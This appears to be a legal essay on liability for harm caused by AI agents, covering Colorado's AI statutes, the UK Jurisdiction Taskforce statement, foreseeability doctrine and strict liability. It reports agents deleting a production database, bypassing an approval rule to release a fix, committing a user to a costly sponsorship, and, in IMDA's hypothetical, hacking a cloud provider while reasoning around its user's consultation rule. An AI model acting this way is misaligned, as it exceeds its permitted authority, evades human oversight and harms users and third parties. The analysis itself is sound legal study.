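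The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have given developers that met its detailed requirements a presumption of reasonable care, which the state's attorney general could rebut. This was a sensible way to limit hindsight bias, because a company could have worked through the requirements before launch and known roughly where it stood. Only the attorney general could have enforced the duty of reasonable care. The attorney general might also have acted before anyone suffered a loss, so the judge would have had no bad outcome to disregard.

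Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), they tried twice but only delayed its start to 30 June 2026. The governor set up a working group in October 2025, and the legislature adopted the group's March 2026 proposal almost word for word.

*Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the original law on 27 April. The attorney general had already said he would not enforce it that summer, and a Trump administration order was challenging state AI laws in general (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*, 2026). Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

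Lawyers give several reasons why Colorado scaled back its law. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) cites scrutiny of the law's breadth by the federal government and the governor. Shook, Hardy & Bacon describe the abandoned standards as vague. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) says many people feared private lawsuits exploiting the law's ambiguities, although the law gave individuals no right to sue. Courts have applied "reasonable care" and "reasonably foreseeable" to new machines for generations, so the complaint about vagueness is only partly convincing. But decided cases made those terms usable, and there were hardly any on discrimination by AI.

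Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), imposes no duty of care. It requires deployers to tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the system's role in it. That person can then have wrong data corrected and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the system, must look at the original evidence, and must not simply defer to the system's output.

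Unlike negligence law, this lets the borrower have a mistake corrected without proving what the lender could have known. But nobody has to look for the pattern of rejections before launch, except to avoid liability under existing discrimination law. The payments firm's customers would probably get neither benefit, since the act excludes activities relating to fraud prevention technology.

The replacement will still limit what deployers can claim not to have known. Developers must tell them in writing about the system's known limitations and risks and when they shouldn't use it, and must notify them of material updates. Developers and deployers must both keep records for at least three years. A lender that received a warning about short address histories in March can't tell a court that it was unaware of the problem in June. But because the duty covers only known limitations and risks, a developer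 that never tests its system on recent immigrants has no such limitation to disclose. The 2024 law addressed this gap by referring to reasonably foreseeable risks.

The act doesn't let individuals sue over violations, but it regulates how courts divide fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases under other laws. Developers and deployers can't shift that responsibility to each other by contract, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

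### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement

Britain has no comparable AI statute, so the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement of July 2026 applies the ordinary law of negligence. The statement doesn't bind courts, but it will probably carry weight. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) reports that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

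The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists the features likely to cause legal trouble: outputs that are hard to predict from inputs, opaque reasoning, and users' limited control. A deployer might argue that nobody is liable for what an unpredictable machine does, because nobody can foresee it.

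The taskforce rejects this by comparing an autonomous act with misuse by a person. As Freshfields summarises the reasoning, a knife maker isn't generally liable for a stabbing, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the causal chain between making the knife and the injury. An AI system's decision is similar in substance to a human one, but it is not clear that anyone else could be held responsible for it. The taskforce therefore expects the developer or deployer to be liable unless that kind of act was unforeseeable, though much depends on what the system could do, how much freedom it had, and how closely people supervised it or should have.

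This conclusion concerns only causation. It does not impose strict liability, so claimants still have to prove that somebody was careless. The taskforce says that without fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", apart from narrow exceptions. The payments firm can therefore lose the argument that its agent broke the chain of causation and still win the case by showing that it tested and supervised the agent properly.

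The exception's usefulness may depend on how broadly a judge describes the "kind" of act. The firm foresaw "closing an honest customer's account", because its own tests showed a 0.5% error rate, but perhaps nobody foresaw "closing accounts because another bank's data feed changed format". The broader description fits English negligence better, since a defendant can be liable without foreseeing exactly how the harm would happen. Under that description, the exception would cover only acts remote from anything the agent was there to do.

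The taskforce discusses the choice of tool mainly for professionals such as doctors and lawyers. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the fullest summary. The final statement, like the draft, says that failing to investigate a system before use is a likely breach, particularly if the system is new or comes from an untested provider. The professional should also understand the system well enough to use it for clients. A professional may even be negligent for not using AI, such as a radiologist who doesn't use a system that could have detected a cancer. Courts will decide these cases by what competent members of the profession do, which will change as the tools improve. A court will therefore need to apply the standard of the time carefully, or it may blame a radiologist in 2026 for lacking a tool that became normal in 2029.

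The taskforce also thinks that failing to oversee a system's outputs is likely to be negligent. The payments firm could oversee its system by checking 500 randomly chosen closures, which would cost $1,500. The reviewer would expect to find two or three mistakes at a 0.5% error rate and ten at 2%, which is usually enough to show whether the firm needs to check the rest. A court could reasonably expect at least that much, even though the Hand formula doesn't require the firm to check every closure at a 0.5% error rate.

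When evidence is missing, the taskforce relies on judges' existing powers. If the uncertainty exists because a defendant failed to keep records, a court can draw inferences against the defendant or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. According to A&O Shearman's summary, experts could also run simulations with different inputs or safeguards to show what would have happened. For example, an expert might rerun the payments firm's agent with the support desk's notes. These measures are optional for judges, unlike the EU's presumptions.

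A few deployers can be liable even though they were careful. *New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) gives the taskforce's example of an NHS Trust, a body that runs public hospitals, which buys a diagnostic tool from a developer. The Trust owes its patients a duty that it can't delegate, so it can't escape liability for a defect by blaming the developer, though it can seek a contribution from them. The paper notes that such duties are rare and make one party answer for another's negligence, so on its account somebody must still have been careless, even if it wasn't the Trust.

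Strict product liability is much narrower in England than in the EU. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. An injured client in England may have a claim without proving fault if the medicine agent runs inside a pill-dispensing machine, but she probably has to prove negligence if the same software sends messages to her phone. The Law Commission, which recommends law reforms, is reviewing this limit.

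| Rule | Whom it binds | Date at which knowledge counts | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability directive | Manufacturers, including deployers that build, brand or substantially modify a product | When the product went on the market, or while the maker could still update it | Claimant proves defect, harm and causation, with help from presumptions; maker proves the defect was undiscoverable |
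| California's AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | When the defendant acted, as in ordinary negligence | Claimant proves negligence; defendant can contest foreseeability but can't blame the AI's autonomy |
| Colorado's 2024 act, repealed before it took effect | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | When the risk was known or reasonably foreseeable | Attorney general proves lack of care; a developer that met the act's requirements starts with a presumption in its favour |
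| UK legal statement, not binding | Developers, deployers and professionals who use AI | When the defendant acted | Claimant proves negligence; a court may draw inferences from missing records |

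## Who should bear harm that nobody foresaw

The UK taskforce would excuse a deployer when its AI system did something of an unforeseeable kind, so someone has to decide how broadly to describe what the system did. After an incident, the defendant describes the exact chain of events, which nobody predicted, while the claimant describes a general sort of harm that anyone could have predicted. Both descriptions can be true, and the court's choice between them often decides the case.

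### One death, two descriptions

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines a hospital whose AI agent schedules treatments and assigns operating rooms. The agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The family sues the developer, which replies that its planning software interacted with the hospital's data in a way no reasonable developer could have anticipated. The family answers that it was obvious a scheduling agent might schedule an urgent patient too late.

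In some American states, the developer could win on this point before a jury heard the case. Judges there decide whether a defendant owed a duty of care, and in states such as New York they look closely at the particular facts when deciding whether the harm was foreseeable. A judge who accepts the developer's description rather than the family's dismisses the claim, and nobody examines how the developer tested the agent.

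*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates three things a defendant might have to foresee. The middle column applies them to the hospital.

| What the defendant must foresee | In the hospital case | Where it matters in negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Some harm | The agent's mistakes could hurt patients | Whether the defendant owed a duty of care |
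| The type of harm | A patient could suffer injury or die | Which losses the claimant can recover |
| The manner of harm | This software would misread this hospital's data | Generally nowhere |

Under this scheme, the family should win the argument over description. American courts have also found harm foreseeable after some very odd chains of events. In a 1938 New York case that Abungu cites, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court held that the death was foreseeable.

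The line between type and manner can be hard to draw, however. IMDA's example is a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company may not have foreseen theft, but it should have foreseen financial losses, if only from bad trades. This stretches the idea of a type, because bad trades lose the client's own money, while the theft takes money from other people. There is also no natural limit to how broadly a type can be described, and "somebody may lose something" would cover every incident.

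The Hand formula suggests a way to choose how broadly to describe the harm. The court can ask which precaution the claimant says was missing, and describe the harm as whatever that precaution would have prevented. Suppose the hospital's agent schedules 5,000 operations a year and has a hundred possible faults, each with a one in 100,000 chance per operation of pushing an urgent patient down the list. Any single fault would do this about once in 20 years, but together they would do it about five times a year. A surgeon who read the list every morning would catch mistakes from all hundred faults, so the court should use the broad description when valuing that precaution. If the family complains instead that nobody tested the agent on the hospital's particular data format, the court should ask whether anyone had reason to suspect that one fault.

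The broad description may also be less prone to hindsight bias. In the German experiment, judges who knew the outcome rated the particular harm as more foreseeable than judges who didn't, but they did not rate the chance of some kind of harm as higher.

### Unpredictability as a developer's choice

Abungu objects to treating an AI agent's unpredictability as a fact of nature. Engineers define a component by its inputs, its outputs and how the two relate, and they leave out everything else. For example, the designer of a coffee machine specifies water, beans and coffee, and ignores where the beans come from. Abungu follows earlier legal scholars in calling these decisions abstraction choices.

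AI developers make such choices on a large scale. They could build simple decision trees or rule-based programs that a person can follow, but they prefer huge neural networks because these are more accurate and can do more. When they train a model by reinforcement learning, they specify a reward and let the model learn how to earn it, so they give up deciding how it will handle each situation. Developers benefit from these choices, so Abungu thinks it unfair to let them use the resulting unpredictability as an excuse when someone gets hurt. Developers can't excuse themselves by showing that the whole industry builds AI this way, because American courts have long held that a common practice can still be careless.

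The argument is strongest where a more transparent system would have done the job. For many tasks, though, the real alternative to an unpredictable agent is no agent. For example, a decision tree that can't read doctors' notes can't replace an agent that reads them. Choosing to build an unpredictable agent for such a task isn't careless in itself.

Abungu's reform has three parts. First, courts would keep the rules that already suit injured people, such as Oregon's, where judges in effect presume a duty of care. Second, judges in other states would stop rejecting claims at the duty stage because of their particular facts. A New York judge would ask only whether someone suffered personal injury through the misuse, malfunction or misalignment (pursuit of something people didn't intend) of the defendant's agent. In Iowa and Nebraska, where judges presume a duty unless policy reasons count against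 it, only extraordinary reasons such as national security would overcome that presumption. Third, juries would still fully examine breach and proximate cause, which asks whether the injury is closely enough connected to the carelessness.

Abungu keeps the full foreseeability inquiry at breach so that a developer can still show that it designed, tested and deployed its agent with reasonable care. If courts relaxed foreseeability there too, careful developers would lose along with careless ones. Claimants don't need that change, because juries deciding breach don't ask whether the defendant could foresee the exact injury. The legal scholar Jonathan Cardi gives the example of two friends who drink the same amount and drive home. They are equally careless, even though one hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers.

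The developer could still argue to the jury, at the proximate cause stage, that the chain of events was too strange. The reform therefore changes who hears the narrow description but does not remove it. It would also send more cases to jurors who already know that somebody died, so remedies for hindsight bias would become more important.

### Choices that deployers make

The hospital in the example didn't choose a neural network over a decision tree and couldn't see inside the agent it bought, so Abungu's argument about developers doesn't automatically apply to the hospital. But the hospital did decide which job the agent would do, what data the agent would see, and whether a surgeon would read the list. Members of IMDA's working group of lawyers similarly noted that several companies in the chain may choose how much autonomy an agent has, for instance by giving it a web browser.

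The argument therefore applies to whatever unpredictability the deployer added. The payments firm chose to let its agent close accounts without asking anyone, and it should answer for that. If the developer changed the model overnight without telling anyone and the agent began to misread addresses, the firm did not choose the change, but it did choose how often to check a sample of closures, and so how long the fault would go unnoticed.

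Abungu's reform would make little difference to most claims against deployers. A hospital, for example, already owes its patients a duty of care, so the dispute would be about breach, which the reform would not change. The reform would matter more if courts extended it to strangers, such as people injured by an agent that somebody else was using.

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that the kinds of harm today's systems cause are foreseeable, because the systems do specific jobs with obvious dangers. A diagnostic tool may misdiagnose, and an autonomous car may crash. A court can therefore treat a deployer's reliance on a fallible system like any other risk and ask whether it was reasonable to take. Herbosch accepts that harms may become less foreseeable as agents become more capable. The argument already fits the payments firm's agent much better than a personal assistant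 that can browse, send messages and spend money.

Herbosch would also expect more care from deployers that know more. If a doctor uses a simple tool and the developer has explained its limits, the doctor should bear something close to strict liability. The user of an autonomous car should face a lighter standard, because nobody can make a fully informed decision about everything the car may meet. This approach is fair to people who couldn't have known better, but a deployer could exploit it by not reading the developer's warnings. To prevent that, courts would have to consider what the deployer should have found out.

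### Published incidents as notice

The more other people's agents go wrong, the more a deployer should have found out before deployment. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that, because of published incidents, every deployer knows or ought to know that agents can exceed their instructions and do irreversible things. On this view, the deployer accepted an agent's unpredictability as part of the risk and can't use it as an excuse. They conclude that no responsible director could approve such an agent without limiting its authority and keeping a way to revoke it. They apply the same reasoning to agents that staff use without permission, because directors must take reasonable steps to learn what is happening in their companies. The conclusion about limiting agents suits Blycha and colleagues, who are promoting their own system for registering and controlling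 them, but the argument about what deployers should know doesn't depend on that system.

Suppose a company gave an agent write access to its live database in June 2026. By then it could have read two warnings in a paper IMDA published in May. The paper cites a press report of a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite safeguards. It also describes an agent that needed the head of engineering's approval to release a bug fix. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent got around the requirement and released the fix.

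*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells the other warning, which appeared in the *New York Times* in March. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

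After reading these, the company could not claim that nobody had imagined an agent deleting live data or evading an approval rule. It would also have reason to enforce approval in the database itself, since the agent might not follow an instruction. A company that launched in February could not have read either.

The payments firm could have learned only from its own pilot logs, not from either warning, that its agent misjudged people who had moved abroad. Notice of a risk also doesn't settle which precautions were worth taking. And hindsight makes the one matching report look more prominent than it was, as with the analyst's note about the school at Minab. It is fairer to ask whether a routine search on the launch date, for agents with similar powers, would have found that report.

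Courts may soon say more about developers' responsibilities. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit followed several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models. These are allegations, not findings, but a deployer that reads about them has good reason to ask its supplier questions.

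### The Reasonable Agent Standard

A deployer that knows agents overreach still needs to know what a court will expect it to do. Yao proposes a Reasonable Agent Standard, addressed mainly to developers, with four requirements:

- The agent describes any high-risk step and gets confirmation before taking it. High-risk steps include those that are irreversible, affect third parties, or commit significant money or legal rights.
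- It shows how confident it is and where its information came from.
- It checks from time to time that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
- Whoever controls the logging keeps tamper-evident records of instructions, actions and approvals. If the records are missing or selective, a court may draw conclusions against that company.

Under this standard, Heyneman's agent would have had to stop and ask before agreeing to the sponsorship.

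These features suit a no-hindsight standard because a court can check whether they existed on a given date. The court does not have to estimate how likely the harm looked beforehand, which is the judgment that knowing the outcome distorts most. But a feature may exist and not work, as the head of engineering discovered.

The first requirement could also be expensive. Closing an account affects the customer, so the payments firm might have to confirm every closure, which costs more than it saves at a 0.5% error rate. A legislature might still want the requirement, for example because the customers had no say in the risk, but that would be a stricter standard than reasonable care.

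Yao would also excuse the user when an agent abandons the user's goal for another one, and would make the developer strictly liable instead. Yao compares the agent to an employee who causes an accident on a private errand, for which the employer isn't liable. Courts would be too generous if they extended this excuse to companies. An agent has no private life, and a company that leaves one running unattended has accepted the risk that it will pursue a different goal. California's AB 316 already stops defendants from relying on the agent's autonomy alone as a defense.

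### When everybody took care

IMDA's working group tested the law on a case in which nobody was obviously at fault. Alice uses an AI agent as a personal assistant and always tells it to ask her before any sensitive step. She instructs it to sign up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Her details are in a document stored with a cloud company whose service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into the company's servers to get them. The break-in prolongs the outage and exposes other people's documents, and some of those people have their identities stolen. In its written reasoning, the agent notes that it would normally have consulted Alice, but judges that she is asleep and the class might fill up.

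Alice did about as much as a reasonable non-expert would, the cloud company had industry-standard security, and the agent's provider had warned its users that the agent might act unexpectedly. The group thought everyone might have taken reasonable care. If so, a negligence claim would fail and the victims would bear their own losses, as the families did at Kunduz. The claim could also fail if a court found that the provider's relationship with the victims was too distant to create a duty of care, or that hacking was too remote from a personal assistant's errands.

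Real cases of this kind may be rarer than the hypothetical suggests. Lawyers with access to the provider's files might well find a careless step, such as releasing an agent with general computer access without testing whether it would break into other systems. The provider's warning would give it little protection against the cloud company, because the warning was in a contract with Alice. Since IMDA published the hypothetical, providers can no longer say that nobody had thought of it. But victims must pay lawyers and experts to look for a careless step, and some will never find out whether there was one.

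### Paying without fault

Under strict liability, the victims wouldn't have to look for fault. At a 0.5% error rate and $400 per mistake, each account the payments firm closes costs customers $2 on average. Under negligence, a careful firm pays none of this, so it will close doubtful accounts even when doing so saves it only $1 each. Herbosch notes that negligence may not discourage people from doing a risky thing carefully but too often. Under strict liability, the firm would leave those accounts open. It still wouldn't check every closure, since compensating customers for the mistakes costs less than checking.

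Strict liability would also spare juries from deciding what the firm should have known at launch, which is the question hindsight distorts most. Hindsight therefore could not make a careful firm look careless. The firm would pay for its mistakes, which it could have budgeted for.

But suppose that closing one of those doubtful accounts also spares customers $3 in thefts that the firm would never have had to refund. Closing it now brings $4 in total benefits and costs $2. A strictly liable firm would still leave the account open, because it would spend $2 to save itself only $1. Herbosch, who takes this problem seriously, proposes strict liability for developers, with exceptions, but keeps deployers under negligence. Where an AI system benefits society at large, Herbosch suggests compulsory insurance or public subsidies to cover part of the harm.

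Some members of IMDA's group also objected that agents can do harm in so many ways that companies might refuse to accept open-ended liability for them, and that users who never pay might become careless. They added that strict liability treats companies that invest in testing the same as those that don't. This last objection seems mistaken, because testing that reduces an agent's mistakes also reduces what the company has to pay for them. Others in the group replied that even a responsible deployer chose to use a technology it knew to be unpredictable.

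Supporters of negligence deny that it rewards ignorance, because firms have a duty to investigate, and the payments firm would be liable for skipping a cheap trial run. But hindsight can also bias how jurors apply that duty, because they have to imagine what the trial run would have found when they already know which customers the agent got wrong. A strictly liable firm has its own reason to do the trial run, since every fault it finds and fixes reduces the compensation it will owe.

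Insurance could protect careful deployers from ruin. An insurer can easily price predictable losses of $20,000 a year. A fault in a model that thousands of companies use would be much harder to cover, because all of them would claim at once. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would discourage companies from using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

Deployers might also recover what they pay from developers. IMDA discusses a rule under which one company compensates the victim first and then claims contributions from others in the chain. Customers would deal only with the payments firm, which they know, and the companies would settle among themselves whose component failed. Those disputes would be slow and technical, though, and the stronger company often writes the contract. If a developer's terms exclude its liability, a small deployer that has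 compensated the victim may be unable to recover the money. The EU's product liability directive lets victims claim directly from developers, but not for the purely financial losses that frozen accounts cause.

The group's possible compromises include limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer cases, capping the amount owed, and covering only people within one or two steps of the agent's action. The last limit would probably cover the cloud company in Alice's story, but perhaps not everyone whose identity was stolen. Who pays matters as much as these limits, because Alice cannot price the risk that her assistant will commit burglary, whereas its provider can spread the cost over all its users.

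Catastrophes need separate treatment. The law professor Gabriel Weil, whose broad view of foreseeability Abungu largely shares, has proposed strict liability for developers of advanced AI because they risk causing disasters too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million. Weil would therefore let courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of something much worse. A payments firm can compensate every customer whose account it wrongly closes, so this argument doesn't justify making it pay more than that.
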